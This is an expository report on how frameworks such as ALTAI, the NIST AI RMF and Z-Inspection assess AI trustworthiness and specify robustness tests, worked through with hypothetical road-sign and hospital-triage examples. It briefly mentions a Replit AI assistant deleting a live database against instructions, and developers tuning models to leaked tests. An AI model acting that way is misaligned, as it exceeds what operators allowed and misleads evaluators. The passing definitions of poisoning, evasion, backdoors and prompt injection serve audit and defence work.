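# How process-based frameworks assess the trustworthiness of AI systems and test their technical robustness

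## What these frameworks assess and what a robustness test must specify

Process-based frameworks are methods for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves trust. They prescribe who takes part in an assessment, which questions they ask, what evidence they collect, and how they reach a conclusion, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. Well-known examples are ALTAI, a self-assessment list from a European Union (EU) expert group; Z-Inspection, in which a panel of specialists examines a system together with the organisation behind it; and AI Verify, a framework from Singapore that combines questions about an organisation's practice with software tests. All three include technical robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep working properly when conditions differ from those its developers had in mind. They vary considerably in how much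 they specify about what to test and how.

### Why a good average score is not enough

Developers usually evaluate an AI system by running it on a set of tasks and reporting the share it gets right. That share is useful, but it does not show how the failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose systems A and B each attempt ten tasks ten times and succeed in 90% of their attempts. System A solves nine of the tasks every time and never solves the tenth, while system B fails one attempt in ten on every task. System A's operator can give the tenth task to a person and leave the rest to the system, but system B's operator has to check every result because a failure could occur on any task.

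*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures this difference. For each task, it takes the share *p* of runs that succeed and computes (2*p* − 1)², then averages the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always or never solves it, and 0 if the system succeeds half the time. System A therefore scores 1 and system B scores 0.64, although their average success rates are identical.

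They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, meaning programs that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one that simulates customer service. Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the others. Oddly, most models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instruction.

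Rabanser and colleagues concede that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they ran each with a single software set-up. But *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports similar findings on much easier material. Its 544 prompts, in 136 families of four, are elementary tasks that people solve easily. Given several tries, the 18 models in the study could solve nearly all of them, but they were inconsistent between runs and when the surface details of a task changed slightly. This was most pronounced in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped little.

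An average also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. An AI assistant from the software company Replit did delete a live database, against its instructions.

Whether a score of 90% is good enough depends on how the system is used. An agent at that level can be a real help to a programmer who reviews each suggestion, but unacceptable in an unattended workflow where its output takes effect at once. The right measure also depends on the use. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but useless, because it misses every case. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a survey of 183 publications, note that computing accuracy is generally straightforward, but choosing the right metric and its threshold is much harder and has no formal guidelines. They add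 that human-centred requirements such as fairness or human oversight call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement as well as metrics.

The reason to involve stakeholders in an assessment is that they have knowledge they can't contribute through a benchmark someone else designed. A doctor knows which mistakes harm patients, an operator knows what the camera sees on a wet night, and the people a system makes decisions about may know of consequences that neither has considered. But a procedure for gathering this knowledge can include all the right people and still finish without producing a measurement.

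### The EU guidelines and the four parts of Requirement 2

Much of the European work starts from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body that the Commission had appointed, put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It holds that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which is the demand that people can understand how a system works and why it decides as it does. From these the group derived seven requirements:

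1. Human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed decisions and can step in when necessary.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and dependable.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls who can use them.
4. Transparency: people can trace how the system reached a decision, and know that they are dealing with AI.
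5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers the system's effects on society and nature.
7. Accountability: someone answers for what the system does, and auditors can examine it.

Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an emerging consensus across organisations and jurisdictions on a set of principles that includes robustness, and names the EU guidelines among its sources. Agreement that robustness is a principle does not establish what an assessor should measure.

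Requirement 2, technical robustness and safety, has four parts. Security concerns resistance to attack, general safety concerns harm to people and their surroundings, and accuracy concerns correct outputs. The fourth part covers reliability, which means working correctly over time and across situations, and reproducibility, which means that the same experiment gives the same result under the same conditions. The group also asks for a fall-back plan in case something goes wrong. The 2019 text places this plan under safety, and ALTAI places it under reliability.

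The parts of this bundle share the aim of preventing harm. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a guidance page from an EU project, quotes the group's explanation that developers should take a preventive approach to risk, so that systems "reliably behave as intended" and cause as little unexpected harm as possible, even when the environment changes or other agents act against them.

Engineers use "robustness" in a narrower sense. Kowald and colleagues, following the statistician Peter Huber, say that a good model gives optimal or nearly optimal results in the exact setting it was built for, gives only slightly worse results when that setting changes a little, and produces nothing nonsensical or dangerous when it changes a lot. The first property is accuracy, and the other two together are robustness. There is often a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A face-detection program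 may be very accurate with one type of camera, angle and lighting but fail when any of these changes, while a slightly less accurate program performs about equally well under all these conditions. A test that compares the two programs only in the original setting will favour the less robust one.

The literature uses "robustness" and "reliability" inconsistently. The EU guidelines treat reliability as part of technical robustness, while Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have adopted. Its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. This definition is close to the engineers' sense but also covers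 security.

In the sections below, *robustness* means a system's ability to maintain its specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. *Reliability* means consistently correct operation under the intended conditions, including across repeated runs. *Requirement 2* refers to the EU's broader category. The distinction matters because an organisation can gather extensive evidence on Requirement 2, including a security policy, a fall-back plan and an accuracy report, without ever changing an input to see how the system responds.

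### Checking the process and testing the system

Assessment includes two kinds of activity. A *process check* is a question about whether an organisation has taken and documented a step, for example whether the team tested its system on poor-quality images and filed the results. A *technical test* is a measurement made by running the system or model on chosen inputs. A team can truthfully answer yes to the process check even if it recorded that its system failed on blurred images, and a system with no paperwork might still pass every test. Process checks cannot replace measurement, but they cover things that tests cannot measure, such as whether anyone has the authority to switch the system off.

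ALTAI is a self-assessment, in which the developer or deployer answers questions about its own system. In an independent assessment, people outside that organisation ask the questions or run the tests. Self-assessment is inexpensive and draws on people who know the system well, but those people also have reasons to want a good result. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found that developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and chose which methods and outcomes to disclose. They also warned that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. This problem affects self-assessments and, equally, independent assessments whose tests have leaked.

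### The five parts of a robustness test

A technical test is only as informative as its description. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists what a tester must specify: the system or component under assessment, the expected behaviour, the disturbances or failure conditions, the evaluation procedure, and the acceptance criteria, which are the results, fixed in advance, that a system must reach to pass. The paper is a literature review whose results 128 practitioners then rated.

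Their running example is an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. The classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when noise degrades the pictures. The table expands this example with invented details about a classifier that recognises road signs.

| Part of the specification | Road-sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Object tested | Version 3 of the trained model, without the camera or the rest of the car |
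| Expected behaviour | The model names the correct sign |
| Disturbance applied | Random (Gaussian) noise on every pixel, with a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range |
| Procedure | Run the model on 5,000 pictures it has never seen, once clean and three times with fresh noise, and count the correct answers |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 90% correct in each of the three noisy runs |

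Suppose the classifier passes the test by getting 97% of the clean pictures right and between 91% and 92% of the noisy ones. If the test did not state how severe the noise must be, the developer could choose noise so faint that almost any classifier would pass. If the test did not state what was being tested, a buyer might take a result about the model for a result about the car, although the camera, the cropping software and the link between them can also fail. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that robustness failures can arise from interactions among components, so a test of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the whole system.

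The acceptance criterion is probably the easiest part to leave vague, and its form matters as much as its level. It can be a minimum accuracy, a maximum change in the output, or a maximum probability of error. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under the disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. On that measure, the road-sign classifier scores about 0.94 in its worst run. A much weaker classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 78% scores 0.975 and looks more robust, even though it misses the 90% minimum. Somebody has to decide which of these measures matters on the road before seeing the results.

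Even a fully specified test supports a conclusion only about the disturbances it covers. Passing a test with noise is no evidence about fog, blur or a vandal's sticker on the sign, so each of these needs its own test. Kowald and colleagues observe that proposed all-purpose robustness scores measure only particular kinds of resistance to deliberate attack. An assessor therefore has to choose the disturbances that matter for the system's use, drawing on what stakeholders know about conditions such as wet nights and dirty cameras.

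The following sections check each framework against these five parts. A framework may specify a part itself, require the assessment team to specify and document it, or not mention it.

### From a test result to an audit conclusion

A completed specification yields a *claim*, a precise statement about what a system does that evidence can support or refute. An example is "version 3 of this model names at least 90% of signs correctly under noise of this severity." Testing produces evidence about the claim, and an auditor judges whether that evidence is sufficient for a stated scope and identifies what it doesn't cover. Besides test results, an auditor may look at logs, monitoring data, design documents and development records. The auditor of the road-sign model would ask whether the 5,000 pictures resemble the roads where the car will drive, and whether version 3 is still in use. Evidence becomes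 outdated because models and the data they receive both change after release. These judgements also matter legally, since the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness.

How much an auditor can establish depends on their access to the system, which is usually described in terms from Casper and colleagues. With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs to the system and study its outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also examine and modify its internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and intermediate computations. With *outside-the-box access*, the auditor gets information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

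*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and shows how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues accept the value of such queries but argue that a rigorous audit needs more. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which ones might cause failures, and typical test sets miss rare failures and hidden backdoors. The two positions are compatible because the first only sets a minimum. Even that minimum rules out a common kind of audit, in which the auditor only reads the developer's documents.

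The noise test on the road signs needs only black-box access. An auditor who wants to find the most damaging small change to a picture, instead of a random one, can search far more efficiently with white-box access, by computing how each pixel affects the answer. The auditor also has to see the training data to check whether it included the 5,000 "unseen" pictures. If it did, the 91% score would be weak evidence of how well the system handles new pictures.

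## Question lists: ALTAI and the NIST risk framework

The simplest process-based frameworks are lists of questions that an organisation answers about its own work, so no outsider needs access to the system. ALTAI is the EU's list, and its closest American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both let the organisation choose its tests, but NIST gives much more advice on how to choose them.

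### How an organisation completes ALTAI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020. The 2019 ethics guidelines already contained a first version of the list, which the European Commission piloted from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The group then revised the list using 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires for technical and non-technical stakeholders, and best practices that organisations submitted through an online forum. The final version has a set of questions for each of the seven requirements.

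The group recommends that a mixed team answer the questions, such as designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, staff who will work with the system, lawyers and managers, and the team may include people from outside the organisation. Before starting, the team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers matters such as discrimination, children's rights and data protection. It then works through the list on paper or in a web tool, and may skip questions that do not apply or add its own. The team does not have to show its answers to anyone else, and the group states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the requirements.

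The web tool returns a radar diagram with a spoke for each requirement, on which higher scores lie further from the centre. It also lists recommendations under each requirement.

### The questions under Requirement 2

Requirement 2 has 33 questions, counting sub-questions, and 26 of them begin with "Did you", so nearly all are process checks. Only one calls for a figure, which is how long the organisation will keep providing security updates.

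Nine questions concern attack and security. The team considers what damage an attack or fault could do, whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate, and which attacks it might face. The list names three attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into the training data. In model evasion, the attacker alters an input so that it looks normal to a person but the model misclassifies it. The third is model inversion, which the document defines inconsistently. The question describes it as inferring the model's parameters, but the glossary describes it as inferring the training data. These two attacks need different tests, and a hospital would probably worry more about the one that exposes patient records.

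The most direct question about security testing is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" A red team is an independent group that plays the attacker, and a pentest is an authorised, simulated cyberattack. The answer can be yes whether the work took one afternoon or six months.

Ten questions concern general safety. They cover whether the team defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use, identified possible threats, planned a backup system, and has a way to recognise when a change to the system calls for a new review. The question of whether the team matched its testing requirements "to the appropriate levels of stability and reliability" comes close to an acceptance criterion, but the team has to work out for itself which levels are appropriate.

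The five accuracy questions cover the consequences of low accuracy, data quality, accuracy monitoring, what the organisation tells users about accuracy, and whether the system's operation could invalidate the data it learned from. According to a footnote, accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications, and it may also be worth monitoring false positives, false negatives and the F1 score, a single number that falls when either kind of error increases.

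The last nine questions concern reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility. The team reports whether it monitors how well the system meets its goals, tests and documents reproducibility, has a tested fall-back plan, and has a procedure for handling low-confidence outputs. It also considers what could go wrong if the system keeps learning while in use. The glossary defines a reliable system as one that behaves as expected "even for novel inputs", but none of the nine questions mentions such inputs. This definition is closer to what engineers call robustness.

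### The questions applied to a triage system

In a hypothetical example, a hospital emergency department uses a program that reads each new patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes, then proposes an urgency category from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait).

The hospital's team starts with accuracy. A wrong category could kill someone, so the team answers yes to the question about critical consequences. The training data come from 80,000 visits to the same hospital between 2021 and 2024. Each month a data scientist compares the program's category with a senior nurse's for 200 patients. Last month the two agreed on 182, or 91%, which is the figure given in the staff handbook. The team has also noticed that nurses now see the proposed category before choosing their own, so future training data may repeat the program's mistakes.

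On reliability, the team tracks how long the sickest patients wait. It ran 500 stored records through the program twice and got identical results. It also logs every output. If the program fails, nurses return to the paper protocol, which they practise twice a year. When the program's confidence is below 60%, it shows no category and the nurse decides alone. The program does not learn while in use.

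These answers are conscientious, and the web tool would flag few problems with them. The table compares them with the five parts of a test specification.

| Part of the specification | What the answers supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The triage program | Which version, and whether the result covers the program alone or together with the nurse who can overrule it |
| Expected behaviour | Agreement with a senior nurse | Whether a category that is too low counts the same as one that is too high |
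| Disturbance applied | Nothing | Missing readings, typing errors, a flu epidemic, patients unlike those in the training data |
| Procedure | 200 patients compared each month, and 500 records run twice | How the data scientist picks the 200 patients |
| Acceptance criterion | Nothing | The level of agreement below which the hospital would stop using the program |

The team measured 91% agreement but never set a level that the program had to reach. The 18 disagreements could all be patients whom the program rated too urgent, which wastes staff time, or all patients whom it wrongly left waiting. A careful team might separate the two after reading the footnote about false negatives, but no question requires it. The repeated run shows that the program is reproducible but doesn't test its robustness, because the team used exactly the same records both times.

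A complete specification might take 1,000 past patients who belonged in category 1, delete the blood-pressure reading from every record, and require version 2.3 of the program to keep at least 990 of them in that category. ALTAI allows the hospital to write such a test, but the hospital can truthfully answer all the accuracy and reliability questions without one.

### Four assessments of one recommender

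*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, September 2026) is a rare published comparison of ALTAI results. The system was an off-the-shelf product recommender on a Norwegian platform where people buy and sell used goods. The three researchers, whose expertise covers human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first practised on one requirement and discussed how to read its questions. Each then completed the web tool separately. At the company, a senior manager and a senior technical employee completed it together.

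The four assessments still differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' around 3, and the company's about 4. Tokas and colleagues conclude that assessors shouldn't read the diagrams as objective measurements. They attribute the variation to differences in expertise, interpretation, assumptions and access to information, but acknowledge that their study can't separate these causes.

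Technical robustness and safety was a partial exception, since it scored low in all four assessments. That agreement is only weak evidence that the recommender is fragile, because the researchers had no performance evaluations or security test results, and the company could not answer several questions about the internals of a product it had not built. The web tool also has no "don't know" option, so people had to guess. A low score may mean only that the assessors lacked information. Better documentation would help more here than with some other requirements, because Tokas and colleagues consider robustness questions verifiable in principle, while fairness questions also depend on values.

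The recommendations were little help. One under Requirement 2 was to put in place measures for the system's "integrity, robustness and overall security" against attacks, which repeats one of ALTAI's own questions as an instruction. Another recommendation was a stop button, which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for an online shop. The tool does not show which answer triggered which recommendation, so the company could not easily tell what to fix first. The company called the method very thorough, but replied "Very little useful" when asked whether the exercise had helped it evaluate the recommender's quality or functionality.

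This assessment covered one component on one platform, and it was a hard case for ALTAI because the people answering its questions had not developed the system. Tokas and colleagues expect the list to work better when an organisation builds the system itself or the supplier discloses everything. They make no claim about how it would perform with full documentation.

### Objections to ALTAI and the case for it

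The team behind Z-Inspection, the panel method, has raised several objections to ALTAI after assessing medical and environmental systems. The most serious is that ALTAI does not validate the answers. If the triage team had misremembered its 91%, or had counted only the easy patients, the procedure would not reveal the error. One of ALTAI's accountability questions is whether independent third parties can audit the system, so the expert group had outside checks in mind, but ALTAI does not verify the answer to that question either.

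The same team found that many of the robustness questions did not fit, because a large part of them concerned cyberattacks and the devices it assessed had no internet connection. This objection is fair but slightly too broad. An offline device is safe from attacks over the network, but someone could still have poisoned its training data before delivery, and an altered image can still fool it. ALTAI lets a team skip questions that do not apply, but the team may wrongly skip a whole group when only some of its questions are irrelevant.

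A third complaint is that the list is static. The July 2020 version predates the wide use of chatbots and AI agents, and it does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The words "such as" before the three named attacks leave room to add it, but a team that relies on the list to learn about threats will miss it.

In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 34 papers about evaluating trustworthy AI and found six questionnaires besides ALTAI and those in international standards. They report that questionnaires are typically time-consuming and that organisations often struggle to answer them because they know too little about external data their systems use. They also found that evaluators used inconsistent criteria and metrics, even for similar industries and methods. They call for benchmarks and acceptable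 thresholds specific to each use; the triage hospital had no such threshold.

The main reply to these objections is that ALTAI was meant only to show where an organisation should look next. The expert group calls the list an "initial approach", and the Z-Inspection team, despite its criticisms, considers it a good starting point for finding the areas that later assessments should focus on. Tokas and colleagues found that the questions prompted useful discussion and revealed concerns. McCormack and Bendechache argue for keeping questionnaires because many aspects of trustworthiness have no metrics yet, so a complete evaluation needs a manual stage.

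This defence is much more persuasive when a team answers no than when it answers yes. If the triage team had no fall-back plan, its answer would reveal the gap immediately, and the remedy would be obvious. But few questions cover how well a team carried out a step or what it found, so ALTAI is better at finding skipped steps than badly done ones. The lack of a "don't know" option is a particular weakness in a tool for finding gaps, because that answer often shows where one is.

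### The MEASURE function of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is also voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides an organisation's work into four functions: GOVERN sets policies and responsibilities, MAP identifies the context and its risks, MEASURE assesses those risks, and MANAGE deals with them. Under each function, NIST lists outcomes the organisation should achieve. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, notes in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* that MEASURE calls for regular testing of validity, reliability, safety and security, among other properties.

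Three of the MEASURE outcomes correspond roughly to Requirement 2. In the first, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far this holds beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. In the second, it demonstrates that the system can fail safely and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. In the third, it evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Demonstrating something takes evidence, so the first two outcomes require more than a yes to a "Did you" question.

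NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* also defines its terms more precisely than ALTAI does. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", and NIST adds that a robust system should also minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or, if it must degrade, does so safely. Security includes resilience, protection against attacks and recovery from them.

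NIST expects anyone who reports accuracy to describe the test method and use realistic test data that represent the expected conditions of use. It sets no required level of accuracy or robustness, and leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement.

NIST gives advice on how to exercise that judgement in an online playbook, whose chapter on this function is *Measure*. The chapter suggests that an organisation define "acceptable limits for system performance" and plan what to do if the system goes beyond them. For instance, the triage hospital would have to write down the largest share of category 1 patients that the program may place lower, and what staff will do if it exceeds that share. That limit is the acceptance criterion missing from the hospital's ALTAI answers.

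Several other NIST suggestions would have changed the hospital's file. NIST advises organisations to record why they chose each metric and which ones they considered but did not use, so a reader would learn whether the team had thought about patients wrongly left waiting. It also advises them to name the risks they will not measure and explain why. If the hospital decided not to test for a flu epidemic, the file would include that decision and the reason for it. NIST also suggests that people who did not build the system take part in regular assessments, and that evaluators break results down by groups such as age or gender and look for clusters of serious failures that an average conceals.

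The playbook gives less detail on disturbances. It suggests checking whether measurements from one context hold in another, and documenting any adversarial or stress testing. It also mentions chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see whether the rest copes, but oddly presents it as a way to check whether data are representative. Its general advice on choosing metrics would not tell the hospital which readings to delete or how many. For the triage program, the NIST material prompts the team to supply an expected behaviour, a documented procedure and an acceptance criterion, but leaves the team to think of most of the disturbances itself.

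NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. None of these subjects affects the definitions of robustness or reliability.

### NIST's testing documents from 2025 and 2026

The Action Plan also gave NIST work on measurement. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists supporting the science of measuring and evaluating AI models among the agency's tasks. The most relevant product so far is NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a proposed international standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

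Much of the outline distinguishes evaluation, verification, validation and testing. Evaluation is the broadest term and means determining, by any documented method, how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against the needs of a particular use and so requires knowledge of the user. The supplier of the triage program could verify it alone, but could not validate it without knowing how this emergency department works. Testing is one of several evaluation methods, and NIST defines it as a "strictly specified determination" of measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. By that definition, answering a question list is not testing, and the hospital's monthly comparison counts as testing only once the team sets a fixed procedure for choosing the patients.

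NIST acknowledges that evaluators generally can't prove by formal methods that a large model meets its specification, and that many findings will be probabilities. As already described, results also go out of date, nobody can test every situation, and a finding about the model alone does not cover the whole system. The outline therefore calls for reports that explain what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and the reasons for their choices.

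The planned standard should help organisations derive tests from their own objectives. NIST says it "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for the four activities), because it thinks the field is moving too fast to prescribe them. NIST invited comments on the outline until September 2025, and on 30 July 2026 it still listed the testing standard as a draft outline. By then it had released a full draft of a companion standard on documentation. After further comments, NIST plans to submit the testing draft to the committees that write international standards, which may change it again.

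Two NIST drafts from November 2026 are narrower. They refer to "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace the term "AI", as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*. The draft report on adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2026) classifies attacks and countermeasures, with a focus on agents. It is open for comment until 18 December and would give assessors common names for attacks, including newer ones than the three in ALTAI. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) seeks comments on how to evaluate uplift, the amount by which a system improves what people can do. Uplift is a measure of capability, and a system could provide a great deal of it and still be unreliable.

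NIST has also begun its own testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. A hospital could use such a grade when choosing a model, but it would still have to test the triage program on its own patients.

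## Expert panels: the Z-Inspection procedure step by step

In Z-Inspection, a panel of specialists questions the organisation, asks for evidence and writes its own list of problems, whereas nobody has to check the answers an organisation gives to ALTAI. The method dates from 2019, when computer scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt tried to apply the EU guidelines to a working AI system. They could assess its technical properties but couldn't judge how well it suited its field or which ethical problems it raised, so they brought in domain experts and ethicists. Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues set out the resulting procedure in *Z-Inspection®* (2021) and believed it was the first for assessing trustworthy AI in practice.

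Zicari, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice*, then drew lessons from a series of healthcare assessments. The developers have revised several steps since the first version and say they kept only changes that proved useful in at least one further assessment. The network behind the method has grown to more than 100 experts, according to *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an article on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal.

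The procedure has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve, and the panel keeps a log throughout. The panel can examine a design, a finished product or a system in use.

### Preconditions, conflicts of interest and boundaries

An assessment starts with a request from the use-case owner, the organisation that develops or deploys the system. The panel first asks who wants the assessment and why, how the owner will use the results, and which stakeholders the assessment will leave out. Zicari (2024), who leads the initiative, also asks whether the results will be public and whether a panel will return later, perhaps with different members. The panel and the owner then agree on how to treat the owner's intellectual property, which can mean non-disclosure agreements and limits on publication. After these discussions, both sides know what to expect and the panel knows which experts it needs.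 If the agreement keeps test results secret, outside readers cannot check them and have to trust the panel.

Frankfurt Big Data Lab's *Z-inspection*, an early description of the project, sets out the original three conditions for an inspection. The inspectors must have no conflict of interest with the organisation they inspect or with the vendors of any tools they use, and someone must assess the inspectors' potential bias. A conflict with a tool vendor only restricts the use of that vendor's tools. If either of the other two conditions is not met, the inspection does not go ahead.

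The use-case owners sit on the panel, so the rule can't require every member to be neutral. Z-Inspection's developers are stricter about outside vendors. After assessing a system that was already on sale, they decided to keep third-party vendors off the panel and to require owners to declare that they have no compromising ties to them. In some assessments, the panel could also communicate with the vendor only through the owner. This keeps commercial interests out of the discussion, but it means the people who know most about the model can answer technical questions only through an intermediary. As a compromise in a Dutch assessment, the company that had built the system supplied technical information in targeted interviews.

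Because owners take part, the method doesn't fit neatly into either category from the first section. The developers describe their first five assessments as self-assessments carried out with the owners, but elsewhere they call their work independent third-party assessment. Both descriptions are partly right, because outsiders write most of the findings, but the owner requests the assessment, supplies most of the information and decides what to do with the advice.

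The panel then defines the boundaries of the assessment, including how much to cover of the people, organisations and rules around the system. For the hospital triage program in the previous section, the boundary could enclose the program alone, the program and the nurse who can overrule it, or the whole emergency department. The panel records the scope in writing, along with the limits of the assessment. A narrow scope can exclude the place where failures start. For example, if the panel leaves out the device that sends blood-pressure readings to the program, it may never ask what happens when that device fails.

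### A team of 10 to 20

The developers found that teams of 10 to 20 people were the most efficient, provided that every relevant field was represented. They give an example of a team with 15 members.

| Role | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | Coordinates the process and the reports, and brings opposing views together |
| Rapporteur | 1 | Takes minutes, manages meetings with stakeholders and organises the information |
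| Use-case owners | 2 | Present the system and supply evidence |
| Domain experts | 3 | Check whether the system addresses a well-stated problem in their field |
| Technical experts | 3 | Assess the model, the data and the evaluation |
| End-user representative | 1 | Contributes the view of people who work with the system |
| Ethicists | 2 | Help the others recognise and describe ethical problems |
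| Legal experts | 2 | Warn of possible liability, privacy and discrimination problems |

The example includes no representative of the people the system affects, such as patients. This seems to be an oversight, because the developers include such representatives in their general list of roles and later assign them a separate working group. The omission would matter a great deal in the triage case, because the program's mistakes harm patients, while its users are nurses.

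A panel can benefit from several experts in the same field. The developers found that clinicians treat different populations and judge a system's effectiveness differently, so a general physician may expect something different from it than a dermatologist does. These differences affect the acceptance criterion of a test. One doctor may care most about missed emergencies and another about false alarms, and a panel with only one of them might never notice that it had to choose which to prioritize.

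A small team may have no expert in a relevant field, and a large one loses time to communication. The developers advise against adding members late because this can unbalance the discussion, although they sometimes had to when they discovered a gap in expertise. Expertise should come before availability and enthusiasm when selecting members, but this is hard to guarantee when the experts are unpaid.

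### From scenarios to verifiable claims

The assess phase begins with workshops in which the owner presents the system and answers questions. *To explain or not to explain?* reports four recorded online workshops for one healthcare case, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants, including people who had initiated the technology. The panel can also use scientific papers and, if the owner provides them, source code and data. It uses this material to write *socio-technical scenarios*, which describe the system's aim, the people involved and what they expect, the process in which they use the system, and the technology and its setting.

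A scenario for the triage program might follow a confused patient who arrives at three in the morning, when one nurse is on duty and the blood-pressure cuff keeps slipping off. The panel can ask what the program does without a blood-pressure reading and whether the nurse has time to notice if the program assigns the wrong category. A nurse on the panel might raise the problem with the cuff, which a list of general questions would probably not cover.

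The scenarios depend heavily on what the owner tells the panel. Z-Inspection's developers noticed that owners tended to control the account of how a system would affect people, even when they had no experience of its wider effects. The developers therefore keep the owner's information separate from the panel's own and ask the owner for precise claims backed by evidence.

In *Starting the Assessment process*, a set of course slides on the method, Westerlund explains that each claim should concern only one property of the system. The examples range from "very accurate" to "98% accurate". The second is better, but a panel still has to ask which patients and errors it covers. Westerlund also recommends preparing a shared evidence base before the inspection starts and keeping a log of questions and answers during it. Panels can break complicated claims into simpler ones with the Claims, Arguments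 and Evidence method, which comes from safety engineering.

This step produces a set of claims, each with its evidence or a note that there is none. According to Zicari, a claim without evidence becomes an assumption, and the panel records it as an "issue", meaning a potential risk. This is a considerable improvement on ALTAI, which accepts a yes without evidence. But the rule applies only to claims that somebody makes. If the hospital never claims that its program can handle missing readings, the panel will notice the gap only if a scenario reveals it or an alert expert raises it.

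Experts may also disagree about what the evidence shows, and each side may have peer-reviewed studies that support it. Z-Inspection's developers advise the panel to record both views instead of choosing one. During the design of a tool for dermatologists, one such disagreement led the owners to refine the tool's main goal.

### Issues in free wording

Next, the panel splits into working groups of people with similar backgrounds. For the example team, the developers suggest one group of domain experts and end users, one of technical experts, one of lawyers and one of affected people, with the ethicists and owners assisting all four. Each group studies the scenarios and writes a preliminary report without consulting the others. The whole panel comments on the reports, and each group then revises its own into a final list of issues.

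The groups describe issues in their own words, which Zicari calls an *open vocabulary*. A radiologist can write that a score looks wrong for a certain kind of image without first deciding whether this is a problem of fairness, safety or transparency. Because the groups work separately, the first confident speaker is also less likely to set the direction for everyone. However, several groups may describe the same problem in different jargon, and someone has to recognise that they mean the same thing.

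To help members with no training in ethics, the panel uses a catalogue of common conflicts between values, which a team led by Jess Whittlestone compiled for the Nuffield Foundation. Its eight pairs include accuracy versus fairness, accuracy versus explainability, privacy versus transparency, and efficiency versus safety and sustainability, but not accuracy versus robustness. A panel may add to these examples, but non-specialists who rely on the catalogue won't find that conflict in it.

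### Three kinds of tension

The panel calls a conflict between values a *tension* and sorts each one by consensus into one of three kinds. The definitions also come from Whittlestone's team, and the examples again use the triage program.

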